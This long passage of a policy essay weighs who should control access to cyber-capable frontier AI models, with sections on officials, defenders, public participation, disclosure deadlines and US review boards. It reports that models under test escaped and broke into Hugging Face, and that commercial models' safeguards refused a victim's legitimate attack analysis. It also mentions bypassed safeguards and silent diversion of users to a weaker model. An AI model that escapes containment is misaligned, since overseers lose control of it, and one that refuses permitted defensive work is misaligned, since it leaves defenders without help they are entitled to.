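### Leave it to security officials

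An intelligence agency may know which hostile groups are trying to steal a model and which networks they have already entered, while a developer often won't. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that most frontier companies' security leaves them exposed to capable states and criminals. A thief who took a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could reproduce its abilities. At least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that such access, together with bypassed safeguards in public models, led the White House to change course in June.

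Unlike companies, officials also have a democratic claim to make these decisions, because they answer to a president and Congress, whom voters can remove. This matters most for the value judgements, because people gain a right to set priorities by winning an election, not by having technical skill.

Officials don't always need to involve the public directly, either. The US National Transportation Safety Board analyses accident risks mainly through experts from the organisations concerned, with no formal public input, and people widely accept the results. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, uses the Board as an example of legitimacy without direct participation, but warns that one or two embarrassing decisions can quickly undo that acceptance. The Board also publishes its findings, so outsiders can see whether it does its job well, whereas they can't assess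 the threshold in the June order because it is classified.

Secrecy weakens the democratic case for leaving the decision to elected leaders, because voters can't reward or punish a judgement they never see. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics. The timing of elections is also a problem, since Americans last chose a president well before Mythos existed. *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, a study of the Dutch response to COVID-19, cites scholars who argue that leaders in a crisis make ethical choices that have clear winners and losers and go beyond the mandate they were elected on.

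Officials might also use safety powers for other purposes. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the administration's turn towards control came soon after a public clash over military use of Anthropic's models. The think tank worries that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline a company they dislike. The paper doesn't show that this happened in June, but with secret criteria, an honest official would have trouble proving that it hadn't.

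### Open the tools to defenders

In June more than 100 security leaders and experts signed a letter against the export controls on Anthropic's models. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the group, which included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). *An open letter* says that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably has better models it hasn't published.

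A restriction that applies to everyone can still hurt defenders more, because attackers ignore it. They use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while defenders have to go through procurement, compliance and audit. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, gives an example from July, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with AI, Hugging Face's security team had to submit the attacker's commands and code, and the safeguards on the commercial models they tried blocked these requests. The team ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

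Ondrejka is chief technology officer of a company that sells planning software to the military, and declares a commercial interest in the access rules. The incident is still good evidence that a safeguard can stop the victim of an attack from investigating it, but it's weaker evidence for removing safeguards. As Ondrejka concedes, the model couldn't tell the defender from the attacker because both needed the same help. An intruder could also steal a verified defender's login. So Ondrejka asks for wider access, but only for verified users whose use is logged, with quick enrolment in emergencies.

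Homeland Security Newswire carries a bolder argument, that as many defenders as possible should have these tools even if some criminals get them too. It compares this with bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The comparison is not very good, because a bug bounty brings one flaw at a time to somebody who can fix it, while a criminal with the model can search any program and tell nobody. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also warned in Fortune (2026) that users of open models can remove the safeguards altogether.

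The open letter also had critics within the security profession. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the start-up founder Zack Korman said that the letter's statements contradicted each other. He added that most defenders would still lack Mythos's cyber abilities because Glasswing was so exclusive. Anthropic doesn't defend that exclusivity as permanent. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so much of its disagreement with the letter's signatories is about timing and safeguards.

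#### Concentrated power and unrepaired systems

The Stimson Center objects to central control because each restriction leaves a few companies and US agencies deciding who gets powerful AI and what answers it will give. Fable 5 is a small example. At launch, Anthropic diverted suspected attempts at *distillation* (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) to a weaker model without telling the user. This protected Anthropic from imitators as well as protecting the public. Two days later, the company apologised and made the diversion visible. The think tank accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use the precedent. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, adds that restrictions limit what start-ups and independent researchers can invent for defenders.

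The other charge is that restricting access to the models draws attention and money away from repairing weak systems. The administration did propose cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency that helps hospitals and utilities. The proposal is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that restricting access caused it. A government could restrict a model and pay for repairs at the same time. Wider access wouldn't fix the systems by itself, since more people searching for flaws would send more reports to maintainers who had already asked Anthropic to slow down. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends open-source tools, money and technical help for water systems and electric utilities, which would need that help no matter who controlled the models.

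The criticism about power is the more convincing of the two, but opening access would only partly answer it. A developer that releases a model to everyone still decides alone what risk everyone else will bear.

### Give a share to those who bear the loss

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, who had worked on policy at the US Environmental Protection Agency, set out three arguments for involving the public in decisions about environmental risk, which Kiss (2014) summarises in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* The *normative* argument is that rule by technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals, so people have a right to take part. The *substantive* argument is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts', or sounder, because lay people notice problems that specialists miss. The *instrumental* argument is that participation makes decisions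 more legitimate and leads to better results.

The argument from right applies strongly to cyber risk. A patient can't choose a hospital by its record of installing security updates, and never agreed to the release of the AI model that an attacker used. The argument holds whether or not the patient would decide well. Its weakness is that it leaves open how large a share of the decision the patient should have. Someone who thinks that voting for a government is a large enough share can fully accept the right and still oppose a separate seat for the public.

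Sharing the decision more widely could improve it, even though few patients know anything about exploits. The National Academies report gives the example of farm workers, who know best how people actually apply a pesticide and therefore how much of it reaches them. A hospital technician may likewise know that a scanner will stay unpatched for months because nobody can spare it for an afternoon. The research on early access lacks this kind of fact. This argument supports including people with experience of weak systems much more than it supports including randomly chosen members of the public.

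Disputes over where to put hazardous waste provide some evidence about trust. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* cites a survey of five Massachusetts towns in which offers of compensation hardly changed people's willingness to accept a waste site. A proposal to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections changed attitudes most. People seem to have wanted some control more than they wanted money, although they might respond differently to an actual site than to a survey.

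An agency that only wants trust may be tempted to consult people just to quieten them. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on participation in environmental policy and found mostly instrumental and legal motives, along with disappointment about what participation had achieved. Webler and Tuler (1998) point out in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making* that opponents of participation also make all three kinds of argument. Opponents can say, for example, that unelected participants have no mandate, that lay people misjudge unfamiliar dangers, or that a public argument will leave people angrier.

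#### Joining analysis with deliberation

The National Research Council's committee proposed a way to include outsiders without asking them to do the experts' work. It distinguished *analysis*, which uses rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions, from *deliberation*, in which people exchange views, consider evidence and try to persuade one another. Deliberation, as the committee uses the term, includes discussions among scientists and officials as well as those involving the public. In its *analytic-deliberative process*, people move back and forth between analysis and deliberation from the start.

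If this process were applied to a model release, the participants would first agree on the question, because finding out how much the model helps attackers requires different tests from finding out who will still be unprotected after 90 days. They would next decide which harms to count, such as whether to include diverted ambulances as well as lost revenue. Analysts would then make their estimates, and people who run small hospitals would check the assumptions about how quickly people install patches. If the participants still disagreed, they would try to find out whether they differed over facts or values, and would ask for more analysis only if it could help.

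Officials tend to consult the public late, once they have a plan to defend and experts have already chosen what to measure. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, analysts studied the effects on health. Many local people also wanted to know about the effects on the economy, and thought it unfair to send the waste to a state with no nuclear power plants. A more precise estimate of radiation doses would not have addressed either concern.

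The committee thought routine decisions need little participation if the routine itself was designed through a suitable process. For AI, this suggests that outsiders could help write the rules for an emergency, and officials could then apply them. The committee acknowledged that it had little systematic knowledge of which methods work, and it based its advice largely on individual cases and its members' experience.

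### Likelihood and acceptable loss

Developers and officials know more than most people about how likely an attack is, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide how much loss is acceptable. In the example of the 90-day delay, Ruth and Daniel disagreed about release without disputing any of the probabilities.

The harder objection is that facts and values can't be neatly separated, so nobody can hand the facts to experts and the values to the public. Fiorino describes Harvey Brooks's view that technical disputes are inherently full of value judgments, and that experts and generalists should work through them together. Experts would estimate the range of consequences, and lay people would represent society's values. Brooks liked the idea of a lay jury, but only for selected issues where people needed to appeal the experts' judgment. His approach seems about right for cyber risk, because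 even someone as sure of her values as Ruth needs an expert to tell her whether hospitals are installing patches.

The point is a stronger objection to developers setting acceptable losses than to officials doing so, because officials' claim to that role rests on elections. But officials who keep the threshold secret have to show that voters can still hold them accountable for it.

### Delay and capture

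Wider participation takes time and money, and the National Academies report warns that people who benefit from delay may call for more deliberation simply to put off a decision. A rival developer could do this to keep a competitor's model off the market, while attackers worked on flaws that defenders might have used the model to find. But closed talks can be slow too. Anthropic and the government took 19 days to restore access to Fable 5. The public can sometimes be consulted quickly, as when about 30,000 Dutch citizens advised their government on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions during the pandemic. Secrecy makes that speed harder to achieve, and some decisions will have to be made before any discussion.

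The danger of capture is better documented. Fiorino describes a water-planning programme in North Carolina in the 1970s that used 17 methods of participation, from newsletters to workshops. More than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and participants overall had above-average social and economic status. An open consultation on AI would probably attract developers, security firms and large banks, most of which already have officials' attention.

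Excluding the public doesn't prevent organisations from capturing the decision, because they can still lobby in private. A better remedy is to choose some participants by lot, as with a jury, and to give poorly organised groups funding, and technical advice from people they trust. Tech Policy Press has published a call to include workers and watchdogs, who are used to arguing with companies.

Groups can also get round a process after it ends, and taking part is worth little if an outsider can cancel the decision without consequences. In US negotiations over by-products of water disinfection, the one significant party that had refused to take part persuaded the Senate to override the result. California's governor almost immediately rejected the priorities from a long and costly public exercise on comparing risks.

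### Where the sides really differ

Decisions about access depend heavily on how soon attackers will have comparable tools. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI had a rival model by the end of that month. The Stimson Center argues against relying on restrictions, citing researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. But even six months, about 26 weeks, is longer than the 12 or 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues consider the best head start for defenders. That lag would give defenders time to patch, though it couldn't support permanent control. The delay would achieve less against the most capable governments. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, believes the major signals-intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years, but outsiders can't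 check this.

The sides also disagree about whether restricting access keeps out more attackers than defenders. Most opponents of gatekeeping still want some controls. R Street, a free-market think tank, frames the question as who gets the tools first, and staged access is one way to put defenders ahead. Ondrejka suggests some useful measurements, such as how long an authorised defender waits for the best tool, how often models refuse approved work and how often defenders fall back on foreign models. Officials and companies could publish these figures without revealing any security flaws. Figures on how many small hospitals install the resulting patches would be even more useful, because they would show whether giving defenders early access helps the people least able to protect themselves.

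Those who would trust developers can cite one impressive example of restraint, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Their argument would be considerably stronger if a second developer gave up revenue for as long without government pressure. Such voluntary restraint is now hard to identify because, with the government making requests and using export controls, a company that holds back may just be avoiding trouble.

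To find out how much a direct public say would change, officials could give an informed group of citizens the same probabilities that officials use and ask how much weight a hospital's losses should carry. If the citizens chose a similar weight to the officials, a direct say would mainly help with trust, but if they chose a very different one, officials would have to explain whose values the current rules reflect. Evidence can't settle whether people have a right to a direct say in risks that others impose on them.

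## How has cybersecurity shared hard decisions before?

Long before AI models could find software flaws, people who found such flaws had to decide whom to tell and when. Researchers and software companies worked out rules for this among themselves. US agencies set up a board to decide which flaws to report and which to keep for spying. The Department of Homeland Security brought in outsiders to investigate serious hacks and to advise on infrastructure and AI. These arrangements have very uneven records, but they give some idea of what might happen if more people shared in decisions about frontier models.

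### Private notice with a deadline

In the 1990s, a researcher who found a security flaw could report it privately to the product's maker, or vendor, or publish it. Vendors could ignore private reports for months. Publishing the details on a mailing list such as Bugtraq usually got the vendor to act, but attackers read the list too. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after a worm spread across the early internet, acted as a go-between for researchers and vendors. In 2000 it announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed.

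*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* grew out of this compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor confirms it and releases a patch, and the finder then publishes the details. A coordinator such as the CERT centre can step in if the vendor doesn't answer or if the flaw affects many companies' products. Anyone who finds a flaw can take part, and usually no law requires them to wait. Vendors take the deadline seriously because the finder can publish without their permission.

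Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's software and other companies', started in 2014 by giving vendors a firm deadline of 90 days to fix the bugs it reported. By its own count in mid-2019, vendors had fixed about 96% of them in time. The team also changed its rules when vendors had a good complaint. It added a 14-day grace period after cases like that of a vendor whose monthly update was due two days after a deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). In 2021 it tried a rule that became known as "90 + 30", which added 30 days so that businesses could install a patch before the details came out, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

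Users still heard nothing while the vendor worked on a fix. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement did not list technical details among the things the team would share (Willis, 2025). A clinic that saw its supplier named would know to expect an update, while an attacker would learn only roughly where to look. This approach partly answers the question of whether users deserve a warning before a fix exists, and it might also suit many flaws found by AI.

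### Shorter deadlines for AI-found flaws

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the 90 + 30 rule. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not, and the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) gave several reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. Attackers with AI are more likely to find the same bug while the vendor is still working on it. Attackers can also turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. The team now finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate over each one.

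Before setting the timetable, the team consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. The vendors worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a harsh deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reported that some might stop trying. The gradual schedule addresses the first worry fairly well but doesn't do much about the second, since Project Zero refuses to let a bug's severity affect its deadline. The team argues that severity changes how much harm a bug can do but not how soon an attacker will find it.

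Anthropic is shortening its deadlines too. For flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. A vendor making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target drops to seven days.

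The two policies differ on when to publish technical details after a patch is out. Project Zero no longer waits, because it thinks attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch anyway. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the fix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises data up to August 2026 in which Google's threat researchers found some support for both views. The researchers thought most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, possibly because attackers were using AI to study patches and announcements. One group exploited an AI-found flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups did so within a week. A 30-day wait wouldn't stop attackers who work from the patch, but it might slow those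 who need the published details.

Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most late patches probably do no harm. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, which makes it hard for a tired volunteer to decide what can wait.

#### Can maintainers keep up?

Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported in 2026 in less than 30 days, except one that took 31.

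Anthropic's figures are much worse. Its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) shows that by 2 November the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had patched 629 of them, or about 12%. That share was up from 6% in early June, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 in the same period.

Many of Anthropic's reports were recent, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Report quality may also explain some of the difference. Project Zero says it files only bugs with a demonstrated effect on security. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Short deadlines seem to work for a modest number of well-documented bugs, but there's little evidence yet that they work for thousands.

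Anthropic promises to agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. This helps maintainers, but it moves some of the delay to before the deadline starts. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report. Users of the software are just as exposed while those bugs wait to be reported, and no deadline applies to that wait.

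Outsiders can at least count the findings that Anthropic has logged. The company publishes a ledger with a *hash* for each one, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, used an early version to show that ten findings had passed Anthropic's own 90-day limit without disclosure and that another 168 would soon reach it. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Garrity could make the check without Anthropic's permission and without learning what the flaws were.

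### When the government finds the flaw

A government that finds a security flaw can report it, which protects everyone who uses the product, or keep it secret and use it to spy on a foreign government or a criminal. The US makes this choice through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, where "equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The White House published the current charter for the process in 2017.

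Suppose an NSA analyst finds a zero-day in a popular office router. Under the charter, the NSA sends a description to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation.

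If the Department of Homeland Security objects to keeping the flaw secret, its experts and the NSA's try to agree. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which has members from about ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy.

The board has to weigh four kinds of interest. To assess the defensive interest, members ask how many people use the router, how easily somebody else could find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value to intelligence, police or military operations. They also consider the damage to the router's maker and to relations with other countries if it became known that the US government had known about the flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. If the members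 can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the NSA should tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision each year, or within one business day if officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

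Neither the router's maker nor its customers have a seat on the board. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, explains that private companies are not members because the review is internal to government. An agency can also skip the review for a flaw it bought under a non-disclosure agreement or got from a foreign partner under certain terms, but it has to report how many flaws it excludes.

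#### One page of results

For years officials said they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed, but didn't say how many that was. The first counts came out as the Biden administration was ending, when Senator Ron Wyden published a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new and 10 were carried over from earlier years and reconsidered. Officials couldn't say how many had since been patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

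The page doesn't show how many flaws the board considered, how many it kept or how many skipped the review. If the 90% figure held for the 29 new flaws, the board kept no more than about three new ones that year, which would be reassuring. The public also can't tell how often the agencies that attack outvoted those that defend, as an aide to Wyden pointed out in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

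The ten reconsidered flaws show that the board sometimes changes its mind. Agencies had kept these flaws for at least a year, leaving anyone who used the affected products exposed without knowing it. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws sold to the government. Those flaws generally lasted seven years or more before somebody reported them or accidentally removed them.

Agencies mostly ignored the process at first. It began in 2010, but Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it knew about, and not in the way the charter required. The process became public in 2014 only because officials wanted to rebut a report that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. A lawsuit forced the government to release the old charter in 2016, and the more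 public-minded version followed a year later. Publicity seems to have improved the process more than its internal rules had, though the agencies may have been improving anyway.

Congress later required annual reports, the only part of the process written into law. By early 2025 the intelligence director's office had published only one appendix, although the requirement goes back to 2018. A legal duty to publish evidently needs a penalty for noncompliance.

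#### Can a secret flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how likely others are to find it. If models like Mythos make rediscovery much more likely, a secret flaw will sooner lose its value to the NSA and become dangerous to the public, so the board should disclose more often. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because AI will find so many more flaws. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle if agencies began finding them at the rate Anthropic does.

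In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball points out that governments are the only fully legitimate organisations with a reason to find flaws and hide them. A company with access to Mythos might well discover and fix a flaw that the NSA was using. Ball wants the US to be able to hack its enemies, but thinks this conflict of interest is a good reason not to give the government sole control over who gets such models. His point applies to the NSA director's role under the June order. The NSA also defends American systems, so its director may well put defence first, but outsiders can't check whether that happens.

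Some people see Project Glasswing as a private version of the same process. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, makes this comparison. It is a loose one, since Anthropic wants the flaws fixed and isn't keeping any for attacks. But in both cases a small group decides who learns of a flaw first, and the people using the software have no say.

### A board to investigate major hacks

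The Cyber Safety Review Board was meant to learn from past attacks. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board. It had about 15 members, split between federal officials and private experts. A senior homeland security official chaired it, and a Google security executive was deputy chair.

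The department chose an incident. The board then interviewed the people involved, gathered documents, and published its findings and recommendations. It could not fine anybody or order a company to change.

Its best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service. In 2023 hackers linked to China obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which identify users to a server. They used the key to forge tokens and get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed first, thanks to detailed activity logs that it had paid Microsoft extra for. Customers without those logs were much less likely to notice.

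In April 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of mistakes at Microsoft. The company had kept a key from 2016 in use long after it should have retired it, and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained it. Microsoft had also left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. The board judged the company's security culture inadequate, and its report became a large part of the public debate about Microsoft.

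Microsoft changed its commitments, and perhaps its behaviour, after the board's report. Its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report, and it tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The report was only part of the reason, because Microsoft had begun a security programme months earlier and faced angry government customers. But it gave those customers specific changes to demand, because it was a detailed public account by people who understood the technology.

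Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, but the board had no subpoena power and couldn't compel a company to hand over documents or testify. A company with less to lose in government sales might have refused. The administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. Another difficulty was that some of the private members worked for competitors of companies the board might investigate. The board's dependence on the department was probably a bigger weakness. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through a software update, but its first inquiry was into Log4j, a flaw in widely used free software.

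In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the board's members. They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. Zero Day soon described the board as "now-disbanded." Because the board was based on an executive order, the administration could remove its members without asking Congress, and the phone companies' customers lost an independent account of what had gone wrong.

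### Advice on infrastructure and AI

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies and government agencies a legal way to talk in private. American law generally requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and publish their papers. The Department of Homeland Security set up the council in 2006 under an exemption from that law, so that power companies, banks, hospitals and other operators could discuss weak points with officials without revealing them to attackers. Each industry had a council for its companies and a matching one for agencies. Members could plan together and give advice, but they couldn't make binding decisions.

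It is hard to judge how much the council achieved, partly because much of its work was private. The department ended the council in March 2025, which left companies less sure of what they could safely discuss with officials. In early 2026 officials were preparing a replacement called ANCHOR.

Some large operators have started coordinating on their own. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among those that launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026. He describes operators losing faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them, and says the alliance's biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. Companies of that size can pay for their own coordination. A rural hospital usually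 can't, so the loss of a public forum matters more to it, even if it rarely had much influence there.

The department's AI Safety and Security Board had a wider membership than any of the others. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, announced it in April 2024 with 22 members. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia, as well as a governor, a mayor, academics and leaders of civil rights groups. In November 2024 it helped the department produce a voluntary framework that set out what AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments should do to use AI safely in essential services.

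The framework was its main product, and let outsiders help write advice but gave them no say over any particular model. The members lost their seats in the same dismissals as the investigators, before the department could show whether companies would follow the advice. The nearest thing to a successor is Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which hasn't yet given outsiders a recognised seat.

### What made people act?

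| Arrangement | Who had a say | Strongest power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Finders, vendors and coordinators | The finder can publish the flaw | In use, with deadlines getting shorter |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Federal agencies only | Deciding to disclose or keep a flaw | In use, with one year of public figures by early 2025 |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Officials and private experts | Publishing its findings | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
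| Infrastructure advisory council | Operators and agencies | Private advice and planning | Ended in March 2025 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | AI companies, operators, local leaders, academics and civil rights groups | Public advice | Members dismissed in January 2025 |

Coordinated disclosure has lasted the best of these arrangements, and it has the least official backing. It doesn't depend on any one government office, so no single official can end it. The researcher who finds a flaw can also threaten to publish it, and both sides know the deadline in advance. People with a seat in decisions about AI models might need a similar power, such as the right to publish an objection by a fixed date. But researchers can put pressure on a vendor because they know something it wants kept quiet, whereas patients and bank customers are usually the last to learn of a danger.

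Broad membership by itself achieved little. The AI board had the widest range of members and produced one advisory document, while the equities board has no outsiders and makes binding decisions every year. This doesn't justify excluding people, but anyone offered a seat should ask what it would let them change.

The bodies also needed different amounts of secrecy. Officials have a good reason to hide a flaw they are using, and an infrastructure operator shouldn't have to publicize its weak points. But the review board was useful mainly because it published its findings. If Microsoft's mistakes had stayed classified, other cloud companies and their customers would have learned much less from them.

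#### A proposed AI threat centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a new AI Threat Fusion Center that would depend on a lot of secrecy. Hersman, a researcher at the institute GovAI and former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks government and industry improvised during the June dispute over Anthropic's models because they had no shared facts and no routine for working together. The center would provide both.

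AI companies would report suspicious users, dangerous prompts and worrying test results to the centre. Intelligence analysts would compare these with classified reports about who is trying to build weapons or steal models, and send back warnings classified low enough for the companies to receive. The centre would also run classified tests on frontier models. Officials and companies would govern the centre together.

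Hersman wants a firewall that stops regulators and police from using shared information to punish the companies that supplied it, along with legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Otherwise a company may find it safer to say nothing, since passing on sensitive findings can break export-control law. The June episode supports her argument, because the Amazon researchers' report led the government to cut off a partner's product, which might make another company hesitate to share a similar discovery.

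However, if a company reported that its model was helping attackers and then released it more widely anyway, the firewall would force regulators to find the evidence again themselves. A narrower rule could protect honest reports without protecting a company's later decision to ignore them.

The centre would also face practical obstacles. Only US citizens could get the necessary clearances, which would exclude many foreign AI researchers, and the clearance process is slow. Rivals worry that pooling information could break competition law. Hersman would start with biological threats, partly because cybersecurity already has more channels for sharing information. The centre might therefore do little at first for a hospital worried about ransomware.

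Hersman's plan deals almost entirely with facts. It could help officials and companies agree on how likely an attack is, which would have been valuable in June. But it includes no one to represent the people who would bear the losses. She prefers a quick, imperfect start to waiting for new laws. That makes sense if the danger is close, but a centre created by executive order could disappear as quickly as the review board did.

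## Who should hold a seat, and with what power?

A *seat* is a recognised place in a decision, with a stated power. The weakest power is the right to learn what is happening and why, in time to prepare. The right to be heard requires officials to consider the holder's evidence and answer it. A vote counts towards the result, and a veto lets one participant block the decision.

Even the weakest power, access to information, is worth having. In December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies threatened the encryption that protects sensitive information. Google, Microsoft, Apple and others urged every organisation to change to newer encryption quickly. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing but couldn't share all the details, according to Reuters' *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*. A small hospital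 got the same advice without the briefing, and had to decide from that advice alone how much other work to postpone.

### Three grounds for a seat

People can claim a seat because a decision affects them, because they know something that would improve it, or because they will be responsible for acting on it. These are often different people. A patient may lose a great deal in an attack without knowing anything about exploits, while a professional hacker may fully understand the exploit and have nothing at stake. The volunteer who maintains the software has to repair it, even if nobody consulted them before sending the report.

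Different reasons for holding a seat also justify different powers. Knowledge is a good reason to hear someone, but an expert's facts are just as useful without a vote. Being affected is a better reason for a vote on how much loss is acceptable. People responsible for repairs need a say in the pace, because a repair plan fails if nobody can carry it out. But being responsible for creating a danger doesn't justify extra votes. A factory that pollutes a river has a duty to clean it up, but that duty doesn't entitle it to decide how clean the river should be.

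#### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the grounds for holding a seat diverge. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. 214 people finished.

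The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating only those they knew about. On five-point scales, they judged how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk and how responsible each actor was for addressing it. Vulnerability covered both contact with AI systems and the harm that would follow. Responsibility combined a duty to lead, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. After each round, the experts saw how the others had voted and why, and could change their answers. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus only if more than 60% of experts chose the median answer and at least 90% came within one point of it.

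AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Affected stakeholders scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this difference a "responsibility gap".

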